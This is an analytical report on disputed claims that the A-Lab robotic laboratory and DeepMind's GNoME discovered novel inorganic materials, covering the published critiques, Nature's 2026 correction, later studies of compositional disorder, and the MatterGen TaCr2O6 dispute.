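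Whether a predicted material is useful is also partly a question of fact. The GNoME paper reports 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which might serve as solid electrolytes in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the examples contain ions such as telluride or iodide. These ions let lithium move easily but tend to break down at the voltages a battery needs.

The critics thought it impractical to compare almost 400,000 entries with the literature by hand, but software could do some of it. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (Widdowson and Kurlin, 2025) describes a program that finds a crystal's nearest known neighbor within seconds. The program can compare the positions of atoms while ignoring their elements, so it should recognize a known crystal that has been given an artificial ordering. Widdowson and Kurlin tested it on the A-Lab's 43 products, not on GNoME's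 predictions.

### Later tests of the predictions

The most direct estimate of how many GNoME crystals would be disordered comes from Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*. They trained a neural network on the ICSD to predict, from a chemical formula alone, whether different elements would share sites. It correctly classified 90 per cent of the compounds held back for testing. They then applied it to a version of the GNoME list with 554,054 entries and classed 80 to 84 per cent as probably disordered, depending on the threshold. For the Materials Project, the range was 39 to 47 per cent.

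With the stricter threshold, the network wrongly flags just under 5 per cent of ordered compounds in the ICSD as disordered. If that error rate also held for GNoME, at least 79 per cent of the list would be disordered. But GNoME's compositions are unlike those in the training data, and Jakob and colleagues attach "a significant degree of uncertainty" to the estimate. They also report that the network flags nine of the critics' ten random entries. This is weak support, because a network that flags 84 per cent of the list would typically flag eight or nine of ten random entries, whether or not the flags were correct.

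*Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) reports a much lower figure. Its automated search found a disordered parent on record for only 0.73 per cent of 50,000 GNoME structures. The two results are compatible because the search counts a structure only if a matching disordered crystal is already in the reference databases. The researchers call their figure a lower bound, and they found plausible disordered parents for many of the GNoME structures they inspected by hand.

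In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tested predictions from the Materials Project, Alexandria and a third database, but none from GNoME. They melted together the ingredients of 34 three-element compounds. Eight formed the predicted structure or another ordered one with the same composition, and only three of those were entirely new compounds. Another ten formed crystals in which elements appeared to share sites. Jakob's network had rated 14 of the 34 as more likely than not to be disordered. The experiments did not confirm the predicted structure for any of those 14, though the X-ray data could not exclude it for three. In two of those three, the elements that might share sites were iron and cobalt, which are as hard to tell apart by X-ray as the A-Lab's tin and antimony.

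This is better evidence for the network than its agreement with the critics, because it comes from attempts to make the crystals. It may not fully apply to GNoME, because the 34 compounds were all suited to melting in an electric arc, and rapid cooling can preserve disorder that slower cooling would remove. It also does not show that computed predictions are generally poor. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that searched a single chemical family and made 15 of the 16 new compounds it attempted. That fits Cheetham's view that the general method probably works but needs a narrower focus.

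The evidence on novelty is less favourable to the critics. In *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026) grouped 167,500 ICSD entries by structural similarity and checked where 5,000 published GNoME structures would belong. Only 36 per cent fell within a group that existed by 2010, compared with 61 per cent of the real crystals reported after that year. The method is meant to keep a trivially reordered crystal in the same group as its parent, so the result is hard to reconcile with the critics' finding of a known relative for all ten entries they checked. However, DeepMind has not fully described how it chose the 5,000 structures for release. An expert may also recognise a relationship that a similarity measure misses.

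Distance from known chemistry also has both advantages and drawbacks, since chemists usually make new compounds by starting from familiar ones. Nguyen and colleagues found the same tendency in the Materials Project's hypothetical crystals, 36 per cent of which fell within known groups, so it is not unique to AI.

Xin and colleagues tried to estimate how many of the predicted materials chemists could make. Their models kept 92,310 of the 554,054 GNoME entries, or 17 per cent. But the models rejected six of the 17 predicted materials that chemists had already made, so the true share could be higher.

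The later work supports Cheetham and Seshadri more on disorder than on novelty, and it hardly addresses utility. None of these studies tried to synthesize a random sample of the materials on GNoME's list. Testing about 100 random entries would be enough to estimate the share that forms as predicted to within ten percentage points, at least for one method of synthesis. If an attempt failed, another recipe might still work.

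## Who found the errors, and how long it took

Nine people wrote the two critiques. Seven chemists re-analysed the A-Lab's compounds, and two sampled GNoME's predictions. Journals published the critiques 99 and 131 days after the original papers, but one of the nine, Robert Palgrave, had made specific objections in public within days. How quickly the errors came to light therefore depends on whether one counts Palgrave's objections or the published critiques. It is harder to say whether anyone else would have found the errors, and the optimistic and pessimistic readings differ mainly on that point.

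### From the first post to the published critiques

| Date | Days since publication | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2023 | 0 | Nature publishes both papers online |
| Early December 2023 | 11 at most | Palgrave has objected on X and written to Nature, and Ceder has replied |
| 8 January 2024 | 40 | The re-analysis of the A-Lab's compounds appears as a preprint |
| 30 January 2024 | 62 | The journal PRX Energy receives the re-analysis |
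| 7 March 2024 | 99 | PRX Energy publishes it after peer review |
| 8 April 2024 | 131 | Chemistry of Materials publishes the critique of GNoME |

By the time VentureBeat covered the dispute, in the week after publication, Palgrave had posted his objections, given an interview and written to Nature that "serious doubts exist over the central claim of this paper". Ceder had answered on LinkedIn, and Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, had responded to his answer on social media. Before the end of the year, Nature's own news section ran a story headlined *Robot chemist sparks row with claim it created new materials*. Palgrave had alerted the journal within a week of publication, but it did not amend the paper until January 2026.

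Palgrave first objected, according to VentureBeat, that some calculated X-ray patterns looked nothing like the measured ones and that chemists already knew some of the materials. An experienced crystallographer can see a bad fit by looking at the plot. VentureBeat did not mention compositional disorder, which became the critics' most common complaint. Disorder takes longer to establish because someone has to look up each compound, find its disordered relatives and work out which peaks an ordered version would add.

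That work was finished by day 40, when Leeman and colleagues posted the preprint, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024). In its abstract, they had already concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials and estimated that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. The abstract published in PRX Energy 59 days later is nearly identical. Anyone who followed the preprint server could read the critics' main findings in early January.

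Peer review changed the standing of the critique. The preprint carried a notice that it had not been peer reviewed, while the A-Lab paper had passed review at Nature. Until March, a reader with no training in crystallography therefore had some reason to trust the paper over its critics.

The 99 days divide into 40 before the preprint, 22 from the preprint to PRX Energy's receipt of the manuscript, and 37 from receipt to publication. This is fast. The critics planned, carried out and published their re-analysis in about two thirds of the 147 days that the A-Lab paper spent under review at Nature, from receipt to acceptance.

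If detection means a specific criticism that others can check, it took days for some of the A-Lab's compounds and 40 days for the whole set. Peer review of the already public criticism took another 59 days. The peer-reviewed critique therefore took months, but it would be misleading to say that it took months to discover that something was wrong.

GNoME's critics were slower to publish, although some of the errors could be recognized without expertise. Palgrave told 404 Media that DeepMind's predictions included H₂O₁₁, and that most high school students could say it did not look right. But someone first had to find that entry among some 380,000 others.

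### Who the critics were

Palgrave is a professor at University College London with decades of experience in X-ray crystallography. According to Chemistry World, Schoop contacted him after his posts and asked if he wanted to work with her on a more complete analysis. Their group had four members at Princeton and three in London, and its article runs to 29 pages. Only Cheetham and Seshadri worked on the GNoME critique. Cheetham told 404 Media that they had spent "quite a lot of time" on a very small subset of the predictions.

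Nobody, including journals and funders, appears to have commissioned these checks. All nine researchers who made them worked at universities, where checking published claims is a legitimate part of a paid job, though rarely the most rewarding part. A chemist who spends December refitting another laboratory's X-ray data has less time to make her own compounds.

None of the four senior critics rejects AI in chemistry. Leeman and colleagues wrote that they hoped to bring autonomous discovery "closer to reality", and Palgrave expected AI to have a big impact in probably every field. Seshadri told 404 Media that he and Cheetham were not "old fashioned people who think these techniques have no place in our science". Schoop, the most sceptical, told *Princeton Chemistry and AI*, a university feature, that her group outperforms AI models "very easily" at predicting materials, but she is helping collaborators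 to build better ones.

The four critics had something at stake. They all work on inorganic solids, and the publicity of November 2023 suggested that machines could do much of that work faster. Any wish to defend their craft matters little for the A-Lab, because anyone with the training can compare the same plots with the same database. It matters more for GNoME, where the critics had to judge whether a compound was a "trivial" extension of a known one. Two chemists with a low opinion of the whole exercise might call more compounds trivial than others would.

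### Whether others would have caught the errors

Palgrave raised the first objection within days, but one case cannot show whether many people could have found the faults or only a few. Such a quick objection is more likely if many could, but it could also occur if a single unusually attentive chemist happened to read the paper that week.

Later agreement from other experts is weaker evidence than it seems that they would have found the errors themselves. When Susan Latturner endorsed the diagnosis in Chemistry World, she showed that the critics were not the only people with the relevant expertise. But she was commenting on an existing analysis, and it is easier to recognise a fault that someone has pointed out than to find it. Schoop's involvement is better evidence. She offered weeks of work on her own initiative, which suggests that she might have acted alone, but she too came forward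 after Palgrave had posted.

There are hints that a wider group was involved. Dairaghi describes pushback from "fellow chemists" on social media. In the correction notice by Szymanski and colleagues, Nature thanks "the correspondents" who raised the issues. The plural implies that at least two people contacted the journal, but they may have been Palgrave and Schoop.

In a separate critique of GNoME, Cheetham and Seshadri also identified disorder as a problem. Their article appeared three months after the preprint on the A-Lab, so the two groups cannot count as fully independent discoverers of the same mistake. Yamamoto's group in Japan came closer to an independent check when it made one of the A-Lab's compounds for its own purposes and found a different structure. If such checks had been the only route to correction, other laboratories would presumably have corrected the A-Lab's list one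 compound at a time, as they happened to need each one.

However, the A-Lab paper's problems got past everyone who saw it before publication: sixteen authors, several of them experienced materials scientists, and Nature's editors and referees. It was published with fits that Leeman and colleagues call very poor, and with "novel" in its title. Evidently, the number of qualified people who look at a paper is a poor guide to whether any of them will object.

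It is unclear why the referees let the paper through. They may have concentrated on the robotics and the recipe planning, which were the main advance, and treated the X-ray plots in the supplement as routine. Latturner thought the approach deserved high-level publication even though she knew about the misidentified compounds, and a referee could have reached the same verdict without checking a diffraction pattern. Schoop told Plump that peer review is "far from perfect" and that many incorrect papers get through.

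The full re-analysis was also more fragile than the first objection, because by April 2024, 404 Media could point to only one outside group that had done it for each of the two papers. Nobody seems to have been checking the critics' work, either. Small errors in Leeman and colleagues' article remained after three weeks as a preprint before submission and the peer review that followed.

If Palgrave had not complained about the worst fits, someone else probably would have soon, but it is much less likely that anyone else would have gone through all 43 compounds by January. A few bad fits would have supported only the modest complaint that the A-Lab had misidentified some of its products. The far more damaging conclusion that it had shown no new material at all required someone to examine every compound.

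### What social media and the press contributed

da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands in labs*, credit a series of "viral threads" by Palgrave with bringing the controversy to public and scientific attention. They describe social media as a space for "real-time peer review". The phrase is apt in that an expert examined the evidence and the senior author answered him, all within about a week. Palgrave needed no editor's permission to publish his objections, and the posts came before Schoop's offer to collaborate.

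A journal editor can hold up a paper until its authors respond to a referee. Palgrave was posting on X and LinkedIn, where he could not oblige the A-Lab team to release its raw measurements and no third party had to decide who was right. Ceder chose to reply, but if he had ignored the posts, the public argument might have stayed one-sided until the preprint appeared.

Besides posting on social media, Palgrave wrote to Nature, the more formal way to report an error. The letter was private, so it could not have led Schoop to him. Without X, the two might still have met over the paper at a conference or through colleagues, but probably later. This is a guess, but it suggests that X mattered more for bringing the critics together than for first detecting the errors.

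Journalists did some of an editor's work. Chemistry World sought an outside opinion and asked Ceder's laboratory for comment, but the laboratory did not reply in time. 404 Media interviewed all four senior critics and obtained a statement from DeepMind that it stood by its claims.

The coverage also introduced mistakes. The news article *DeepMind's robot chef cooks up 'novel' materials with a side of controversy* described the A-Lab's products as compounds predicted by GNoME, although the targets came from the Materials Project. 404 Media counted one DeepMind researcher among the A-Lab paper's authors, but Merchant and Cubuk both signed it. In the social scientists' article, da Silva and colleagues describe the A-Lab's errors, then praise "Szymanski et al. (2023)" as a model of human-AI collaboration, for an autonomous laboratory that confirmed several previously unreported inorganic compounds.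 That citation seems to refer to the A-Lab paper itself.

### What made detection possible

Four circumstances helped the critics: published diffraction patterns, a register of known compounds, wide publicity and secure jobs. The sources document the first three, and the posts the critics held suggest the fourth. We can only infer what would have happened if any one of them had been missing.

The A-Lab team's supplementary file included a refinement plot for every reported compound and the structure files used in the fits, which gave critics unusually helpful evidence. Chemistry World's *The challenges – and importance – of questioning published results* notes that some "sleuths" have been remarkably effective, especially in biomedicine, where much of the key data is pictures, and that problems in chemistry and physics are harder to spot at a glance. Refinement plots are an exception because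 a bad fit is visible.

Without the plots, the critics could still have looked up the compounds' formulas and found that disordered relatives of many of them were already known. But they could not have shown that strong peaks were missing from the models, or that the peak expected from ordered Mg₃NiO₄ was absent. The A-Lab team could have replied that its samples really were ordered, and nobody outside the laboratory could have contradicted it. Raw data would have been better still, and would have spared the critics from digitising images.

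The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database helped the critics as much as the plots did. They used it to find lead-antimony compounds described in the 1980s and to get the known structures from which they built alternative fits. Without it, they would have had to rely on memory and search decades of journals. They would probably still have recognised some of the compounds and seen that the fits were bad, but they could hardly have prepared the claim about two thirds of the successes in 40 days. Access to the database was not enough by itself, since the A-Lab team had screened its targets against it too, but the critics knew to look for entries that were nearly the same.

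Publicity gave people a reason to check the work. DeepMind and Berkeley Lab both promoted it on the day of publication, and the Materials Project, which was adding GNoME's results, had more than 400,000 registered users. If the A-Lab paper had instead appeared in a specialist journal as "Automated synthesis of 41 inorganic powders", its readers would have been at least as expert, and some would surely have noticed the problems with the fits. But they would have had less to gain from writing a detailed rebuttal, and knowledge of the faults might have stayed private among solid-state chemists. If so, the episode is weak evidence of how well the field detects errors in papers that nobody advertises.

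The evidence that job security mattered is the weakest. Palgrave and Schoop were professors when they criticized a prominent Berkeley group, and the critique of GNoME targeted one of the best-known companies in AI. A doctoral student hoping to work at either place would have had more to lose by posting the same objections under her own name. Some would probably have kept quiet, but silent critics leave no record, and nobody has reported such a case here. Five other people did sign the A-Lab critique, which listed the two professors as contacts.

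GNoME offers a rough check on these guesses. It had at least as much publicity as the A-Lab, and its critics worked at a major research university and could use the same register. But they had no set of measured patterns covering the list, because DeepMind had made none of the crystals and, by its own count, other laboratories had made only hundreds. The critique came a month later than the A-Lab's and covered only a small sample. The length of the list alone would explain much of that. Even so, publicity, a good register and willing experts were not enough to get more than a tiny part of the list examined.

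## What changed in the published record

Nature published its correction of the A-Lab paper on 19 January 2026, 782 days after the paper and 683 days after PRX Energy published the critique. Robert Palgrave had written to Nature within 11 days of the paper's publication, so the journal received the objections at least 771 days before it published the correction. Nature's review of the original manuscript had taken 147 days.

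The notice gives no dates for the steps in between, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay was due to the authors, the editors or the referees. The scientific work alone probably does not explain it. The main new task was refitting 40 X-ray patterns by hand, and the critics had gone through all 43 compounds in 40 days using digitised plots.

### From 41 compounds to 36

| | November 2023 | January 2026 |
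|---|---|---|
| End of the title | "synthesis of novel materials" | "synthesis of inorganic materials" |
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Compounds the A-Lab made | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%), with 4 more inconclusive |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Successes from recipes modelled on the literature | 35 | 30 |
| Total after people reheated some samples | 43 (74%) | 38 (67%) |

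The team first removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which was in the training data by mistake and so was not new even to the A-Lab, leaving 40 successes from 57 targets. They then re-analysed the 40 by hand, confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. They kept those four among the 57 targets, which gives a more cautious success rate than the 68 per cent (36 of 53) they would have got by leaving them out.

The correction removed five successes, all from recipes that the software had modelled on published ones. It kept all six successes from the program that learns from failed attempts. If the remaining identifications are right, the correction hardly affects what the paper reported about that program.

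Szymanski and colleagues also changed the wording throughout. "Materials discovery" became "materials synthesis" in the abstract and in a section heading, and "unreported targets" became "targets". In 2023, they wrote that their success rate showed that calculations could identify "new, stable and synthesizable materials", which they have now cut to "synthesizable materials". Nature replaced the web page and the PDF, and attached an annotated copy so that readers can check the edits.

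### What "novel" is now said to have meant

In the notice, Szymanski and colleagues wrote that their claims of novelty had been "subject to misinterpretation". They had meant that the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

This is hard to reconcile with the original text. The authors described the targets as new to the lab, but they added in the same sentence that, to the best of their knowledge, 52 of the 58 had no previous synthesis reports. They also wrote that they had to simulate the targets' X-ray patterns because the targets had "no experimental reports". In the corrected version, the reason is that the A-Lab "is given no prior experimental reports", which describes what the software receives, not whether such reports exist. Readers who took "novel" to mean new to science had understood the 2023 paper correctly.

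Szymanski and colleagues disclose more in the revised supplement, where a ten-page table lists any earlier work on each target. The table covers 42 compounds that the team reported making, of which 36 were confirmed, four were inconclusive and two needed human help. For 38 of them, the team cites an earlier report of the same composition or a closely related one. The oldest reports are from 1985.

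The team could hardly have known about some of these reports. The description of CaFe₂P₂O₉ as a mineral, for instance, came out after they had submitted their manuscript. But MnAgO₂ had been in the literature since 2007, although its structure entered the ICSD only in 2021.

The supplement even weakens the case for novelty where the critics had left it open. Leeman and colleagues had cited no earlier report of the phosphates that combine calcium with cobalt or manganese. For the cobalt compound, the supplement cites a 1990 paper on pigments, and for the manganese compound it cites a 2009 paper. The critics had also thought that a solid solution with the composition Mn₂VPO₇ had not been reported, but the supplement cites a 2000 paper on the crystal structure of one.

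That leaves four compounds for which the authors found no earlier report: CaNi(PO₃)₄, KBaGdWO₆, KBaPrWO₆ and Mn₇(P₂O₇)₄. If the A-Lab made any composition new to science, it is probably one of these. The authors do not claim that it did, and they think CaNi(PO₃)₄ probably belongs to a known family of phosphates.

The table also makes it possible to compare how the A-Lab did on known and unknown compounds:

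| | Targets | Reported as made | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier report of the same or a related composition | 44 | 38 | 86% |
| No earlier report found | 13 | 4 | 31% |

These counts include the four inconclusive compounds and the two that people reheated. Even if all four belong in the first row and none formed, the share there would be 77 per cent. Thirteen is a small number, and the authors had more reason to search for precedents for the compounds in dispute than for those they had failed to make. Still, the gap is large, and a simple explanation is that a compound someone has already made can be made.

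After the correction, Szymanski and colleagues still treat the high success rate as evidence that calculations can identify compounds that chemists will be able to make. But most of the successes are compounds that earlier chemists had already made, or close relatives of them, which weakens that conclusion. Targets that nobody had reported were a harder test of the calculations, and the A-Lab failed to make most of them.

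Known compounds are a better test of the recipe-writing software, as long as the earlier reports were not in its training data, because a failure can't be blamed on a target that is impossible to make. The new title, which refers to faster synthesis rather than novelty, describes this achievement more accurately.

### What the robots made

The original refinements came from a program with little training relevant to the A-Lab's targets, which contained 33 elements. According to the supplement, Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight X-ray patterns, all from samples of a single compound, Li₂MnO₃, and rewarded it for reaching a close fit in as few steps as possible. They tested it on three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide, and it recovered roughly the right proportions.

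For the correction, the researchers refitted the original measurements. They checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks, and if one could, they compared the two fits. They also searched databases of known compounds for by-products that the software might have missed. For each of the 36 confirmed compounds, they report getting a satisfactory fit only when they included the target. Referees examined this re-analysis, so it carries more weight than Gerbrand Ceder's LinkedIn posts.

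The test shows that the powder contained the target, but not that it was mostly the target. The authors acknowledge that many samples contain "prominent byproducts", which they attribute to incomplete reactions in the four hours that the A-Lab heated each sample. They still describe the automated analysis as generally reliable at identifying the main component. A critic could accept that some of these powders contained the target and still object to calling the synthesis a success.

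The result also depends on what counts as the target. Szymanski and colleagues accept "either an ordered or partially disordered version" of it. This rule was in the methods section in 2023. In the correction, they moved it into the main text, explained that databases of calculated crystals list only ordered structures, and added seven references on such databases and on disordered materials. They also wrote that the calculations behind these databases "cannot represent partial atoms". This is true of the standard method, but Leeman and colleagues had described ways around the problem.

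Under the rule, a powder of the tin pyrochlore Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ containing only the disordered form known since 1986 would pass the test, because no fit would work without "the target". Leeman and colleagues reject the rule, so the two sides could agree on every peak and still disagree about whether the A-Lab had succeeded.

| Compound | Leeman and colleagues | Revised supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Mg₃NiO₄ | A well-known disordered mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides | "Pure phase" after reheating; cites a 1992 study of the same mixture |
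| Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ | The known disordered compound, plus tin oxide | Cites the 1986 report, in which tin and antimony share sites |
| Ba₂ZrSnO₆ | Four known compounds explain the main peaks; the disordered version is about a fifth of the powder | Cites a 1996 report of the disordered version |
| K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ | The model missed peaks that match chromium oxide | Cites a 2002 report in which titanium and chromium share sites |
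| CaNi(PO₃)₄ | The data cannot show whether calcium entered the crystal | No earlier report found |

The supplement does not list any of the five compounds as a failed synthesis, but its table does not show which compounds had inconclusive results. The remaining disagreement over Mg₃NiO₄ and the tin compound is mostly about definitions. The disagreement over Ba₂ZrSnO₆ and K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃ is also about how much of the intended compound formed.

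By a rough count, the definition accounts for somewhat less than half of the difference between the two sides' totals. Leeman and colleagues accepted three compounds. For another 13, their only complaint was that nothing showed the predicted ordering, so under the authors' rule their total would rise to at least 16. It might reach 20 if every sample without a very poor fit counted, although the critics never endorsed those identifications. The authors now claim 38, including the two that people reheated. Most of the rest of the difference comes from samples whose original fits the critics called very poor, a complaint the authors answered with new fits. The updated data files include fits made with and without human help, so other crystallographers can judge whether the new ones are good enough.

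Both sides of this dispute use the number 36, but for different sets. Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 samples that the A-Lab had originally graded as full successes. In the correction, 36 is the number of compounds that the authors confirmed by hand, out of the 40 that the robots had reported making. Y₃In₂Ga₃O₁₂, for example, is in the critics' 36 but not the correction's, because the robots failed to make it and people had to reheat the sample. The referees therefore did not uphold the same 36 samples that the critics had examined.

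### The four inconclusive compounds

The corrected paper marks the four inconclusive compounds with purple bars in a chart of all 57 targets. Neither the notice nor the supplement's tables name them. Szymanski and colleagues explain that X-rays alone could not distinguish these targets from other known compounds. CaNi(PO₃)₄ illustrates the problem because its X-ray pattern resembles that of a calcium-free compound, though it may not be one of the four.

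In 2023, 130 recipes were counted as having produced their targets. The corrected figure is 30 per cent of 353, or about 106, so roughly 24 fewer recipes now count as successful. Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ presumably accounts for the two recipes missing from the total. If no other verdicts changed, the four inconclusive compounds had at least 21 successful recipes between them, an average of more than five each. The A-Lab apparently identified each of these targets in the products of several recipes. That could happen if it kept mistaking a common product for the target, but also if the target was easy to make.

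The A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory, tries new recipes only when it classifies the earlier ones as failures, so wrongly classifying a recipe as successful can also end the search for one that works.

Mapping the elements in individual grains with an electron microscope might have resolved some of these cases. The team had access to this method, but the only such map in the supplement shows the product of a failed synthesis, CaCr₂P₂O₉, where it helped show that phosphorus had evaporated. The re-analysis of the reported successes relied on the original X-ray data, so it could not resolve cases where those data were ambiguous.

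### Where the old claims remain

In June 2026, five months after the correction, the paper's abstract on PubMed Central, a free archive run by the US National Library of Medicine, had the corrected figures of 36 compounds and 57 targets. But a one-sentence summary just below it still contained the old claim that the A-Lab had "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds". The link to the correction was near the end, after the acknowledgements, so someone who read only the top of the page would have found two incompatible results and no explanation.

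The University of Minnesota, where one of the authors works, still listed the paper by Szymanski and colleagues under its original title in its research database that month. The University of California's repository, eScholarship, has the paper under the old title and a separate entry for the correction. Unless someone replaces the file or links the two entries, a reader who downloads the paper there will get the 2023 version.

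Journals have even less control over publicity. The University of Minnesota's *Collaborative breakthrough AI research involving Assistant Professor Chris Bartel published in Nature* announced the paper under its old title. Such pages record what a university said at the time, and a press office has little reason to revise them two years later. News reports could warn readers sooner. Chemistry World reported in 2024 that a critique had found no new materials, but the paper remained unchanged until 2026.

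Dairaghi reports the corrected total of 36 but gets the correction slightly wrong, writing that manual inspection revealed a "12 percent rate of misattribution". That figure seems to come from dividing the five compounds dropped from the total by the original 41. One of the five, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, was dropped because it was in the training data, not because anyone had misidentified it. The other four were judged inconclusive rather than wrong. The notice supports saying that the authors could not confirm four of the A-Lab's 40 identifications, or 10 per cent.

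The corrected paper kept its original date, page numbers and identifier, so "Szymanski et al. (2023)" can refer to either version. A 2024 citation for the discovery of 41 new compounds now leads readers to a paper that reports 36 and doesn't call them new. In 2026, da Silva and colleagues cited the work for previously unreported compounds, shortly before or after the correction removed that claim. One citation can't establish a pattern across the literature, but it shows how easily a corrected claim can continue to circulate.

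The corrected paper also does not cite the critique by Leeman and colleagues, and the correction notice thanks unnamed "correspondents" without citing any publication. Readers of both documents will learn that people raised concerns, but not that a peer-reviewed article disputes most of the identifications that the correction upholds.

### What the correction means for GNoME

The notice applies only to the A-Lab paper. The A-Lab team could remove compounds from its list, but it is less clear what DeepMind would correct in the GNoME paper, since the paper's critics did not say that the company had miscounted its predictions.

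The corrected A-Lab paper includes a caveat that calculated crystals are ordered even when the real materials may not be. The same caveat would suit the GNoME paper, which lacks it even though Amil Merchant and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the GNoME work, co-wrote the A-Lab correction. Adding it would not require DeepMind to withdraw any predictions, and it would tell readers about the limitation that both groups of critics considered most important.

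Many GNoME users might also miss a notice in Nature, because they work with the database and may never open the paper. The database can change without the journal acting, and the version that Jakob and colleagues analysed in 2025 was already much larger than the list in the paper. The database's maintainers could flag the entries that are probably disordered, which would help users more directly than an amendment to the article.

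### Correction or retraction

Journals generally retract a paper when readers can no longer rely on its main findings, and correct it when they still can. The choice for the A-Lab paper therefore depends on which finding one considers the main one.

If the paper's main finding was the discovery of new materials, there is a good case for retraction. The claim of novelty was in the title and abstract, and it was much of the reason the paper attracted attention outside chemistry.

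The case for correction rather than retraction is that the paper also described a working robotic laboratory, and the critics did not dispute that it worked. They accepted the X-ray measurements as genuine but objected to the interpretation. The recipe-planning methods do not depend on whether the compounds were new. Referees had also examined the re-analysis, which confirmed 36 identifications, so retracting the paper after that would have been odd. Leeman and colleagues would presumably reply that most of those identifications remain unproven, but the notice does not record whether the correspondents accept the outcome.

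On balance, correction seems the better remedy, because retraction would have cast doubt on the robotics and the measurements as well as the claim of discovery. But the authors could have been more candid in the correction. They attributed the problem to misinterpretation, when they could have cited the published critique, named the four inconclusive compounds, and said that the claim of novelty was mistaken.

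## Whether later AI materials claims repeated the errors

MatterGen, a Microsoft system that proposes new crystals, is the best test so far of whether correcting one paper keeps later ones from making the same mistake. Nature published the MatterGen paper in January 2025, and at least one of its referees had read the critique of the A-Lab.

### MatterGen and the lesson of the A-Lab

GNoME mostly altered known crystals and discarded the bad results. MatterGen works more like an image generator, refining a random arrangement of atoms step by step into a crystal. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues trained it on about 608,000 computed structures from the Materials Project and Alexandria (*A generative model for inorganic materials design*, 2025). Users can ask it for a crystal with a particular property, such as strong magnetism or resistance to compression.

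Nature released the referees' reports as a *Peer Review File* (2025). In the first manuscript, a structure counted as novel if it was absent from the team's reference databases. The third referee, citing the preprint by Leeman and colleagues, wrote that this was "certainly not enough". In response, the Microsoft team added 117,652 disordered structures from the ICSD to its reference set. It also wrote a "structure matcher", a program that tests whether two ordered crystals could be versions of the same disordered one. In one search for magnetic materials, this stricter test cut the number of apparently new candidates from 248 to 59.

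A critique of one paper led a referee of another to demand a check, which removed many doubtful claims before outsiders had to dispute them. Among the later cases, this is the clearest evidence that criticism of one paper prevented errors in another.

The same referee also complained that nobody had made any of the predicted materials, so the team tried to make four of them during the revision and reported making one. That compound, TaCr₂O₆, became the paper's proof of concept and is now in dispute.

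### The dispute over TaCr₂O₆

Zeni and colleagues reported that their product was a disordered version of the predicted material, with tantalum and chromium sharing the metal sites of a common structure called rutile in a ratio of one to two. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) argues that this material was already known. Chemists reported TaCrO₄, a rutile with equal amounts of the two metals, in 1971, and others solved its structure a year later. The dimensions of the repeating units in the two reported structures differ by at most 0.6 per cent. The published oxygen positions look different, but a quarter turn of the crystal makes them coincide within measurement error.

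Mikkel Juelsholt, a chemist at Humboldt University of Berlin, also found TaCrO₄ in Microsoft's own data. The disordered compound was in the reference set the team used to check for novelty, and three ordered versions of it were in the training data.

He then refitted Microsoft's X-ray pattern, starting from the known compound, and a standard measure of misfit fell from 3.6 to 1.5. In the new fit, tantalum occupied 43 per cent of the metal sites rather than 33 per cent, and leftover chromium oxide made up 10 per cent of the powder by weight rather than 2 per cent.

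The same measurements gave two compositions because the models treated vibration differently. Atoms in a crystal vibrate, which weakens some of its X-ray peaks. Microsoft's published model had no vibration, which is physically impossible. Tantalum scatters X-rays much more strongly than chromium, so including too little tantalum in a model can compensate for leaving out vibration. When Juelsholt fixed the vibration far below his best-fit value, he still got 41 per cent.

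The recipe offers a rough check, since the team mixed two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom. Suppose that none of the metal evaporated and that tantalum fills a share *x* of the metal sites in the main compound. In 100 grams of product, Juelsholt's 10 grams of chromium oxide would contain 0.132 moles of chromium. The other 90 grams would contain *n* moles of the main compound, where *n* = 90 ÷ (84 + 129*x*). For the total amount of chromium to be twice that of tantalum:

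0.132 + *n*(1 − *x*) = 2*nx*, so *x* ≈ 0.40

This is close to Juelsholt's 43 per cent, which has an uncertainty of two points. But Microsoft's 2 per cent of chromium oxide would give about 35 per cent tantalum, which is close to Microsoft's own figure. Both fits are roughly consistent with the recipe, so the main reason to prefer Juelsholt's is that it allows for the vibration of atoms. He warns that his composition may also be wrong, because the paper does not describe the X-ray instrument in enough detail. He suggests measuring the sample again.

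Juelsholt acknowledges that nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆ before. But chemists knew that tantalum and chromium form rutile solid solutions over a wide range of proportions, so a new composition in that range is easy to predict. He would count a new composition as a discovery only if it lay in an unexplored region or if its exact proportions gave the material a valuable property.

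Zeni and colleagues had asked MatterGen for a material with a bulk modulus (a measure of resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals. Their four measurements averaged 158, which is 21 per cent below the target. They took the highest, 169, as their best estimate because the sample was probably not fully compact, and this allowed them to report a result within 20 per cent of the target. According to Juelsholt, the known compound reaches 181, so an existing material would have been closer to the target than the new one.

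### How much of the error recurred

Juelsholt's title says that MatterGen "predicts compounds from the training dataset", and he writes that the model cannot distinguish its predictions from its training data. These claims are broader than his evidence, which concerns one compound. He could not identify any other known compound among the publicly available predictions, apart from some iron oxides that the Microsoft team had already described as probably disordered.

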